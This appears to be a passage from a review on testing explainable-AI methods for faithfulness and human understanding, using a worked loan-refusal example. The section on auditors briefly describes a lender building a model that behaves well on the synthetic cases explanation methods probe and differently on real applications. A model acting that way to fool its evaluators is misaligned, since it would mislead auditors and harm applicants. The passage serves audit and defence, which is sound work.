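Nobody appears to have built the matrix. Every cell needs an experiment in a real application, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expected this to be expensive. They wanted public collections of real problems, such as suspected discrimination in lending, with experts employed to test explanations on them. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) started from the hidden qualities to design explanation methods, but did not collect the scores that were meant to reveal them.

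Lage and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, have tested some of the guesses. They wrote sets of rules by hand and varied their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms recurred. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to verify one, or to say whether changing an input would affect whether the recommendation was correct. The recommendations were meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

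New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. An earlier report on these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), estimated that each extra line added 3 to 4 seconds to the response time and each new concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds. Naming a concept once, instead of spelling it out wherever it occurred, slowed readers down by about 12 to 15 seconds, although the researchers had expected it to be quicker. Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra complexity mainly slowed readers down, which matters more to a nurse at a bedside than to an applicant reading a letter at home.

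The pattern held across the tasks and both kinds of recommendation, which Lage and colleagues take as a sign that common design principles may exist. But the agreement between meals and medicines is weak evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately gave the two settings the same logical structure.

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues came closer to the matrix in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). They consider it impractical to test every explanation with every task, and point out that the results of such tests don't carry over well. For example, one study found LIME best for helping people answer "what if" questions, while another found a different method best. The researchers therefore replaced the columns of methods with properties such as faithfulness, robustness (similar explanations for similar cases) and complexity.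 They used a computer program to simulate a user receiving attributions with different mixtures of these properties, then tested the program's predictions on real people.

As predicted, faithfulness mattered for spotting forbidden inputs and predicting the model's output, robustness mattered for "what if" questions, and whether short explanations helped depended on how much mental effort the user could spend. This supports the idea that a task's needs can guide the choice of explanation, but the study covered only three tasks and one type of explanation. The simulated users also most closely resembled the best-performing participants, so a lender should be cautious about using them to predict how a struggling applicant will read a letter.

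### Twelve properties or seven

Other researchers have concentrated on listing what a test could measure. Nauta and colleagues derived twelve properties of a good explanation from earlier work. Dembinsky and colleagues, in their January 2026 review, found 362 publications that had introduced or modified a metric that requires no people. They combined these metrics into 41 groups and assigned the groups to seven desiderata, or desirable qualities. Their account of how the two lists relate can be put in a table:

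| Property in Nauta and colleagues | What it asks | Place in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true to the model? | Fidelity |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Consistency |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Continuity |
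| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this outcome from others? | Plausibility |
| Coherence | Does it agree with what people already believe? | Plausibility |
| Compactness | Is it short? | Parsimony |
| Covariate complexity | Does it use concepts people understand? | Parsimony |
| Context | Does it fit this user's needs? | Mostly plausibility |
| Composition | Is the format clear? | Left out |
| Confidence | Does it state how certain it is? | Left out |
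| Controllability | Can the user interact with it? | Left out |

The remaining two desiderata are coverage, which asks whether every case gets an explanation, and efficiency, which includes the time needed to compute one.

Dembinsky and colleagues merged correctness and completeness because an explanation that omits an important input misrepresents the model, and because the two are hard to measure separately. Keeping them separate is better in a specification, because the lender can fix an incomplete letter by adding the missing input, but has to find out what went wrong if the letter is false. A single fidelity score could be equally low in both cases, so the lender couldn't use it to tell them apart.

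The frameworks also disagree about consistency. For methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, Nauta and colleagues expect two models with identical outputs to get identical explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same result by different reasoning. Their objection holds if the explanation is supposed to describe that reasoning. If it only states what would change the result, as a counterfactual does, models that always give the same outputs should get the same explanation.

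Nauta and colleagues recommend covering as many properties as possible, while Dembinsky and colleagues prioritize fidelity. They also sort metrics by how much they interfere with the system. Some use only the explanation or the model's outputs, some alter the input, and others alter the model or need specially constructed data. A lender with a fixed model will mostly use metrics that don't alter it.

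Neither framework gives a pass mark. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a threshold for good quality, and suggest comparing scores with those of random or very simple explanations. Their list also leaves out most qualities that have to be tested with people, so an explanation could do well on all seven desiderata and still not help an applicant who needs to know what to do next. According to Stumpf and colleagues, another framework they reviewed also neglected trust, reliance, mental effort and satisfaction.

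The lists of proposed properties keep growing. One speaker at the seminar had counted nearly 250 in 160 publications, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) uses another framework, with 30 properties. A lender does not need to choose between the lists, because its specification already states what would show each answer to be wrong. It can use them to check whether it has forgotten something.

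### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. Of these, 253 contained phrases suggesting a test with people. The team read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included some form of human study, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

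The figure of 128 is best read as a minimum, because nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and required a word such as "human" or "user" directly before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the phrase "user study" did not qualify an abstract. The search would have missed Nofshin and colleagues' paper, whose abstract mentions "user studies" and "real users" but none of the required combinations. They cite a survey that found 97 papers with user studies at leading venues in five years, which also suggests that 128 is too low for the whole field over a decade.

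The total of 18,254 papers is also very broad, and includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a wider test with people is probably unnecessary. They excluded reviews, workshop papers and work in other languages. They argue that even if their search was wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested with people.

Nauta and colleagues got a much higher figure by reading the papers themselves. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020, 22% included a user study, and 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so roughly one paper in twenty reached the application-grounded level. These figures are a better guide to how developers test new methods, though they may not hold for less prominent venues or later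 years.

Suh and colleagues' most reliable finding is that 109 of the 237 on-topic papers they read had not tested their method with people, although all 237 used language suggestive of human testing. Some of the 109 simply called their method explainable by design. Of the 128 that had tested with people, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Counting such studies as validation overstates how well the field has tested its methods.

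### What to write down before testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to report what the problem's formal statement leaves out, the level of the evaluation, the relevant features of the task and those of the explanation. The study designs that Stumpf and colleagues sketch add the people concerned, the comparison groups and the measures. For one claim about the loan letter, a plan could contain these entries:

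| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Refused applicants who read the letter can identify a change that would get them approved |
| What the formula leaves out | Whether a change is realistic for this applicant |
| Task and user | One refusal, no time limit, no knowledge of credit scoring |
| Explanation | Up to three changes in euros, with no newly defined terms |
| Check without people | Run the model with every change the letter proposes |
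| Participants | Lay people playing refused applicants, then applicants the lender has actually refused |
| Comparison | A refusal without reasons, and a letter by an experienced loan officer |
| Main measure | Share of participants who choose a change that the model would approve |
| Result that would count against the claim | A share no higher than with the refusal without reasons |

The plan should also state the number of participants and how the lender chose it. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that lay people can play applicants in an online study, but doubt that they can play specialists such as hiring managers, so the lender should test claims about loan officers with loan officers. If participants will see the system's recommendations, the plan should state how many of those recommendations are wrong, and the researchers should report results for right and wrong recommendations separately.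 They should also keep participants' ratings separate from their answers, since people can feel they understand a letter and still choose a change that would get them refused again.

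## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The lender can check by computer whether the loan letter is true to the model before anyone reads it. To check a counterfactual, the lender runs the model once with the change the letter describes. Attributions and surrogates are harder to check because they don't specify a particular result, and real data doesn't come with correct explanations to compare them with. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, notes that only simulated data can provide such explanations.

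Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests, which make up many of the 41 groups of metrics in Dembinsky and colleagues' review. Each common test can pass a false explanation or fail a true one, so a lender has to know how a test works before relying on its result.

### Agreement near the case

One test treats the explanation as a small model and counts how often it makes the same decision as the real one:

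agreement = (nearby cases where both decide alike) / (all nearby cases tried)

Suppose the lender explains the refusal with the rule "refuse if there is a late payment, otherwise approve". To test the rule, it keeps the debt at €2,000 and varies the other two inputs:

| Monthly income | Late payments | Score | Model | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | 0 | 20 | Approve | Approve |
| €3,000 | 1 | 12 | Refuse | Refuse |
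| €3,500 | 0 | 25 | Approve | Approve |
| €3,500 | 1 | 17 | Refuse | Refuse |
| €4,000 | 0 | 30 | Approve | Approve |
| €4,000 | 1 | 22 | Approve | Refuse |

The rule matches the model in five of the six cases and fails for the person who earns €4,000 and has paid late. An agreement figure means little unless it is compared with the figure for a rule that uses no information about the applicant. Here, a rule that approves everyone matches the model in four cases.

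The result also depends on which cases are chosen. If the lender leaves out the two cases at €4,000, the late-payment rule matches the model every time. If it adds two at €4,500 instead, the late-payment rule and the rule that approves everyone both match in six cases out of eight. The lender should therefore choose the cases before it sees any results, for example by using all real applications within a stated distance of this one.

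Agreement also doesn't show that the explanation names the right inputs, as Rudin pointed out about ProPublica's account of COMPAS. Suppose the lender sends a reminder letter after every late payment and records it. On the lender's files, the rule "refuse if there is a reminder letter" would then match the model as often as the same rule about late payments, although the model has no input for reminders. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) warn in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that explanations with similar agreement scores can describe the same model in inconsistent ways. The lender can find out which one affects the model's decisions by changing the reminders and the late payments separately.

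### Replacing inputs in order of importance

An attribution ranks the inputs, so a tester can replace them one after another in that order and watch the output. If the ranking is right, the earliest replacements should have the largest effects. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes the two usual versions for image classifiers. In a deletion test, the tester removes the top-ranked pixels first and expects the score to drop quickly. In an insertion test, the tester adds them to a blank image and expects the score to rise quickly. The average output over all the steps summarises the result:

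mean score = (1/n) × Σₖ s(x with its k top-ranked inputs replaced)

For a refusal, the replacements should raise the loan score quickly. Compared with the typical applicant, income counted most against our applicant, then the late payment, then debt. Swapping in the typical applicant's values gives these scores, starting from 12:

| Inputs replaced | In order of importance | In reverse order |
|---|---|---|
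| One | 22 | 17 |
| Two | 30 | 25 |
| Three | 35 | 35 |
| Mean | 29.0 | 25.7 |

The correct order does better, as it should. The six possible orders average 27.3, so a ranking has to beat that to do better than chance.

This test ignores the sizes of the shares. An attribution of −90, −2 and −1 would also score 29.0 if it put the inputs in the right order, even though an applicant reading it would conclude that debt hardly mattered. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure that partly accounts for size. The measure is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each input's attribution and the change in the prediction when that input changes, so doubling every share would not affect the result.

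A stricter measure is infidelity, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give as

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change to the inputs, φ · I is the change in output that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual change in the model's output. Lower scores are better, and the loan model's own weights score 0, the best possible. The applicant's Shapley shares score worse. Moving all three inputs to the typical applicant's values changes the model's output by 23 points, but the shares, used directly in the formula, predict a change of 3. The shares correctly divide up the gap between two cases, but the formula needs the effect of each unit of change, so a tester who overlooked this difference would reject a true explanation.

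### The choice of replacement

The result of a replacement test also depends on what the tester puts in place of the applicant's values. Here are the mean scores for two rankings, first with the typical applicant's values and then with those of the debt-free colleague on the same salary:

| Ranking under test | Typical applicant | Debt-free colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Income, late payment, debt | 29.0 | 20.7 |
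| Debt, late payment, income | 25.7 | 27.3 |

Changing the comparison case makes the best and worst of the six rankings switch places. Each of the two is right for one of the comparisons, so a tester who uses a different comparison case from the explanation will mark a correct explanation as false.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in image classification. They ran a deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted inputs. They also proved that the problem exists even for a model as simple as a weighted sum. If the tester sets inputs to zero, the best attributions multiply each weight by the input's value. If the tester adds random noise instead, the best attributions are the weights alone. For our applicant, debt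 ranks above the late payment when inputs are set to zero (10 against 8) and below it when noise is added (5 against 8).

### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacement can also produce cases that never occur. Suppose a lender's model uses total debt and monthly loan repayments. If a tester sets the debt to zero but leaves repayments at €300, the applicant is now repaying loans they don't have. The training data included no borrowers like this, so the model wasn't trained to score them. If the output changes a lot, the tester can't tell whether debt matters or the model is reacting unpredictably to a strange case.

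Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

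This problem especially affects insertion tests because they start from a blank image. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings look steadier than deletion rankings when the replacement changes, but that 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data. A method can do well on these tests by quickly making the picture look normal again. None of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. Their own replacement, an image computed to leave the network's last internal layer inactive, reduced this trade-off but did not eliminate it.

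*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared possible replacements by substituting them for randomly chosen inputs and measuring how well the model still performed. This helps identify replacements that confuse the model, but a replacement may also lower performance only slightly because it leaves the original information in place. A lender has an easier task, since it can change related inputs together and use values from real applicants with similar finances.

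### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed a test around their finding and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
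4. Repeat this for other shares, and compare the results with those of a random ranking.

The lower the accuracy after retraining, the better the attribution method scores. To check the test, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless inputs were gone. On photographs, the three basic attribution methods they tried were no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

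But retraining changes what the test measures, because the new model isn't the one that made the decision. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), which applied ROAR to data in tables, notes that ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a specific prediction. Suppose a lender removes late payments from its records and trains a new model that can use reminder letters instead. The new model would be almost as accurate as the old one, so ROAR would wrongly make late payments look unimportant to the old model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend removing inputs in stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last of a group of redundant inputs has been removed.

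ROAR can also give a good score to an explanation that carries no information about the model. An explanation that named income for every applicant and every model would score well if income were the best predictor of repayment. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution's ROAR score can improve while the attribution loses all its information about the model. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the model, since the blur uses only the heatmap. Yet in the paper's experiments, one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, although some of the differences were small. With ROAD, a later variant meant to avoid ROAR's distortions, the figures were 78 and 76.

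The cause appears to be the shape of the removed area. When Song and colleagues hid half of each bird photograph behind randomly scattered pixels, the retrained model was still right 71% of the time, compared with 28% when they hid half behind one random rectangle. They chose both masks without using any information about the model. Lenders are unlikely to face this distortion, because a loan application has no neighbouring pixels to blur, but they will face the problem with redundant inputs.

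### Randomisation checks

A randomisation check damages the model and tests whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two versions. In the first, the tester replaces a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputes the explanation each time. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training examples, trains a network until it has memorised them, and compares its explanations with those of a properly trained network. Both versions calculate

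similarity = corr(φ(x; trained model), φ(x; randomised model))

A high value means that the explanation barely depends on what the model learned. For example, a letter-writing program might pick whatever sounds bad in an application without using the loan model. If the lender changed the model's weight on debt from −5 to +3, the program would still cite debt as a reason for refusal, and the check would detect this.

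Adebayo and colleagues found that two methods of explaining images, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same heatmaps before and after randomisation. These heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its heatmaps still looked like the original bird after randomisation, but the pixels marked as counting for and against the prediction were unrelated to those in the original heatmap. Someone who only looked at the pictures could have mistaken a heatmap from a randomised network for one from a trained network.

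A method can fail a sanity check for reasons other than ignoring the model. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) blame the choice of task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may well produce similar heatmaps. Yona and Greenfeld paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for the untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one. The paper relies on example heatmaps, so it casts doubt on the original verdict but doesn't show how accurate the method is in general.

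Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. First, the check favours noisy methods, and random noise gets an excellent result because one set of noise doesn't resemble another. Second, randomising the layers nearest the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those earlier layers ignore part of the picture, that part stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do, and a faithful explanation should still show this. They also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and watched the output. This replacement test has its own weaknesses, so it doesn't settle which test's verdict is right.

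Randomisation checks are useful for catching explanations that have nothing to do with the model. Failing one is a reason to investigate, but passing shows only that the explanation changes when the model does, and the explanations before and after the change might both be wrong.

### Stability under small changes

Similar applicants should usually get similar explanations, although *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* allows an exception where the small difference between them also changes the prediction substantially. A tester can measure instability as

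instability = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for any x′ within distance r of x

The loan model's explanations are stable. Another €10 of monthly income would change income's share only from −10 to −9.9. LIME is less reliable because it draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different weights. Running the method twice on one unchanged case is a sensible first check, because any difference must come from the method.

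Stability is not evidence of truth, since a letter that gives income as the reason in every case is stable. A true explanation may have to change abruptly, as it does with the version of the loan model that deducts another 6 points from anyone who owes at least €2,000 and has also paid late. If our applicant's debt rises from €1,990 to €2,000, the late payment's share changes from −8 to −11 and debt's from about −5 to −8. A lender that chose the most stable explanation method might get one that hides this threshold, which is what an applicant just above it most needs to know.

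### Models with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know the right explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for data in tables. It generates examples with 20 inputs, of which only five affect the outcome, and calculates the correct attribution from the formula behind them:

share of input j = |wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σ |wₗ(xₗ − x̄ₗ)|

Here x̄ⱼ is the average value of input j. If we use the typical applicant's values instead of the averages, our applicant's correct shares are 43% for income, 35% for the late payment and 22% for debt. The formula drops the signs, so an explanation could get a perfect score even if it presents a fact that helped the applicant as one that hurt.

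There is also a gap between the planted formula and the model. A neural network trained on the examples may have learned something slightly different, and a faithful explanation should describe what the network learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore measure the correct answer on the trained network itself. Their tabular data has three inputs, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth, and the importance of an input is

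gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with input j one step lower)

The altered case is always one that could have appeared in training, so strange inputs are not a problem. The picture tests build on an earlier dataset of invented birds with removable beaks, wings and tails, whose training images include birds with parts missing. Tests of nine explanation methods across tables, silhouettes and time series found significant limitations.

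The planted answer still depends on which question the test's designer chose. The outcome in the tabular test depends on a weighted sum of sine curves, which flatten out as an input approaches 1. If the network has learned this, lowering an input from 1 by a single step changes almost nothing, so the importance that the test counts as correct is close to zero. Compared with an input of 0, though, an input of 1 contributes its full weight. A method that correctly measures the difference from 0 will therefore do badly in a test based on the single step. *XAI-Units* (2025) offers test models whose correct attributions are defined relative to a stated comparison case, so a tester can match the comparison to the method.

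Planting a shortcut in the training data tests a looser claim. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block, in a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100% of each class's training pictures and trained a separate classifier at each level. The more a classifier relied on the block, the less importance an explanation should have given to the real content of the picture. On a dataset of faces, one method's attributions to that content increased instead, and they rose sharply when every training picture contained the block.

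A lender can run a similar test by inventing applications, labelling them with the loan formula, training its usual type of model on them and checking whether its explanation method recovers the right shares. If the method can't recover three known weights, the lender shouldn't use it to explain real refusals. Even a method that passes may fail on a model with 1,650 trees and closely related inputs.

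### Whether the metrics agree

Two sound tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In the version of the loan model with the extra 6-point deduction, our applicant scores 6. Suppose the letter can name only one reason, and the lender is choosing between income and the late payment:

| Reason named | Score after replacing only that input | Score after replacing everything else |
|---|---|---|
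| Income | 16 | 25 |
| Late payment | 20 | 27 |

Comprehensiveness measures how much support for a decision disappears when the tester removes the named reason. The late payment ranks first on this measure, because replacing it raises the score by 14 points, compared with 10 for income. Sufficiency measures how much support remains when the tester keeps only the named reason. Income ranks first here, because keeping only income holds the score down to 25, compared with 27 for the late payment.

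Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can contradict one another in this way. They argue that none of them is the one correct measure, because an attribution or a list of reasons can be read as more than one claim about the model. Listing "the late payment" as a reason could mean that the applicant would have scored much higher without it, or that it would have kept the score low by itself. An applicant who wants to dispute an entry needs the first claim to be true, so comprehensiveness is the better test for that letter.

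Shanklin and colleagues apply the argument to US refusal notices, using a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that selects reasons by their Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the estimated risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 units of the joint effect to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would reduce the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects, but they conclude that the comparison case should be close to the approval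 threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant fell short of it.

Studies differ on how much faithfulness metrics agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best explanation method on one metric was often the worst on another. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports a similar conflict between the deletion and insertion metrics. Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement when they applied 17 metrics, covering faithfulness and other qualities, to 13 explanation methods for models that read scanned documents. Five kinds of faithfulness metric, including sufficiency and the area under a deletion curve, correlated strongly.

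That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these metrics all measure how the output changes when inputs are replaced, and a flaw in the replacement could bias them all in the same direction. Occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method, also works by covering inputs and measuring the change in output, so it had an advantage in these tests.

Two of the faithfulness metrics in the same study barely distinguished between the methods. Infidelity gave nearly all of them the same score. Monotonicity gives a method 1 if the output moves steadily in one direction as the tester changes the inputs, and 0 if it ever reverses. Small fluctuations produced a 0 in most cases. A lender that reported only one of these metrics could truthfully say that its explanations were as faithful as anyone else's.

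Comparing an explanation with random attributions shows whether a metric can tell them apart. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) made this comparison for SHAP and LIME. It measured how well their rankings of the inputs matched the model's sensitivity to each one, on a scale where random attributions scored about 0. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On wine quality, where the eleven chemical measurements are correlated, they scored 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods clearly contained information about the models, but far less when the inputs were correlated, as income, debt and repayments are in real credit files.

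Faithfulness can also conflict with other qualities. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on film reviews in which DeepLIFT scored best on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP's explanations matched human reasons most closely. If the three scores were averaged, an explanation could make up for lower faithfulness by being convincing.

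Developers are also building explanation methods that directly optimise these tests. *Learn to Rank* trains one on deletion and insertion, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. A high score on the test a method was optimised for is weak evidence that its explanations are true to the model, and the same problem arises when a counterfactual search is scored on distance. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* partly addresses this by repeating its evaluation with different replacements and adding a randomisation check.

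### What an auditor can conclude

Everything so far assumes that the lender wants a true explanation. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks that manipulate explanations, and Shanklin and colleagues warn that a creditor could state an innocuous reason when a protected characteristic was the real reason. A lender often needs no technical skill to mislead, because it usually chooses the explanation method, the comparison case and the test, so it can try several combinations and publish the one that looks best. It could also build a model that behaves well on the artificial cases that explanation methods generate and differently on real applications.

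An auditor should not treat a harmless-looking explanation, or a good faithfulness score supplied by the lender, as evidence that the model is harmless. The auditor needs access to the model that made the decisions and a record of the applications it received. The auditor should first check that the model reproduces the recorded decisions, since a lender could hand over a different model. The auditor can then choose real applications, change the suspect input along with anything that would realistically change with it, and run the model again.

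A single run in such an audit can prove a letter false, or show that a refusal depended on the applicant's recorded sex, regardless of the attribution. But if changing the recorded sex makes no difference in 10,000 runs, the auditor can report only that the model did not respond to that change in those applications, since it may still use other inputs as proxies for sex.

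## Testing whether people understand the model better

A letter can describe the model accurately and still confuse the person who reads it. Researchers test for this by asking people questions about the model and comparing their answers with what the model does. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave three such tasks as examples of human-grounded evaluation.

### Three tasks

Suppose the lender is choosing between two letters to our applicant, who earns €3,000, owes €2,000 and has paid late once:

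- **Letter A:** We would have approved the loan at an income of €3,800.
- **Letter B:** We require 20 points and you scored 12. A typical applicant earns €4,000, owes €1,000, has never paid late and scores 35. Compared with that applicant, you lost 10 points on income, 8 on the late payment and 5 on debt.

In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. The lender could ask, "Which letter explains the refusal better?" No answer counts as wrong, so participants might pick the false letter about a short time in the present job if the lender included it.

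In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a given input. The lender could ask, "Another applicant earns €3,500, owes €1,000 and has paid late once. Will the model approve the loan?" Someone who has read letter A has to guess, but someone who has read letter B can subtract 5 points for income and 8 for the late payment from the typical applicant's 35, and work out that the model will approve the loan because the score is 22.

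In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. The lender could ask, "What one change would have got the first applicant approved?" Letter A is easier to use for this question because it contains an answer, while readers of letter B have to calculate one.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used a version that is easier to mark. They showed people an altered case and asked them to predict the model's new output. For the loan, the question could be, "What if the first applicant earned €3,400 and owed €1,200?" The score would be 34 − 6 − 8 = 20, just enough for approval.

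Readers do better on one task with letter B and on another with letter A, so the lender should choose the task that resembles what readers will do with the letter.

### What to compare the score with

Suppose the model approves 75% of the applicants in a forward simulation test, and people who have read the letter predict 78% of its decisions correctly. Anyone who answered "approve" every time would get 75% without reading anything. The following formula gives the share of the remaining room for improvement that participants achieved:

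gain over guessing = (accuracy − accuracy of guessing) / (1 − accuracy of guessing)

In this test the gain is (0.78 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.12. If the lender instead chose cases so that the model approved half of them, guessing would score 50%, and 78% correct would be a gain of 0.56.

Participants can also do well by guessing the truth instead of the model's output. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, and a good classifier usually can too, so participants who ignore the explanation will often match the classifier. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

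Researchers also need a group that sees no explanations. Participants usually study some cases together with the model's decisions, and they can learn from these alone, for example, that late payers are often refused. The comparison group should therefore see the same cases and decisions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) added another group, which saw heatmaps that were made without the model and highlighted eye-catching parts of a picture. This group shows whether people improve merely because a heatmap makes them pay more attention.

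Finally, the explanation must not give away the answer. A letter that begins "We refused your loan because" makes it pointless to ask what the model decided. LIME's explanations have the same problem because they include a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had explained, so their own forward test explained some cases and tested people on others.

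Copying €3,800 from letter A is enough if the lender claims only that applicants can find a change that would get them approved. To claim that applicants understand the model, the lender has to ask them about changes the letter doesn't mention.

### The first controlled experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted inputs. In the first two experiments, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the weights or saw only the prediction. All versions made the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

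People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Showing all the weights therefore helped only when the model had two inputs.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

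Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. Their fourth experiment supports this, because a warning about the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. A loan officer busy checking the sum 30 − 10 − 8 might similarly miss that the late payment is dated before the applicant's eighteenth birthday. Predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes are different skills, so the lender should test them separately.

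Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the new cases again. The table combines the results of the forward and counterfactual tests:

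| Method | What students saw | Change in accuracy, income (points) | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) | Average rating out of 7, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few inputs | +11.3 | +1.0 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always leads to the same output | +5.0 | +1.7 | 5.0 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step changes that reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | A similar known case | +1.7 | +3.7 | 4.2 |
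| Composite | All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | 5.1 |

Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 71% of the income model's outputs and 63% of the review model's. In the table, only LIME clearly improved predictions, and only for the income model, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers analyzed the two kinds of test separately, the prototype method also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points.

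These are two significant results out of 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one on average. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects from the other methods. Every student saw explanations in the second round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Colin and colleagues raised this objection and assigned a separate group of people to each condition in their own experiments.

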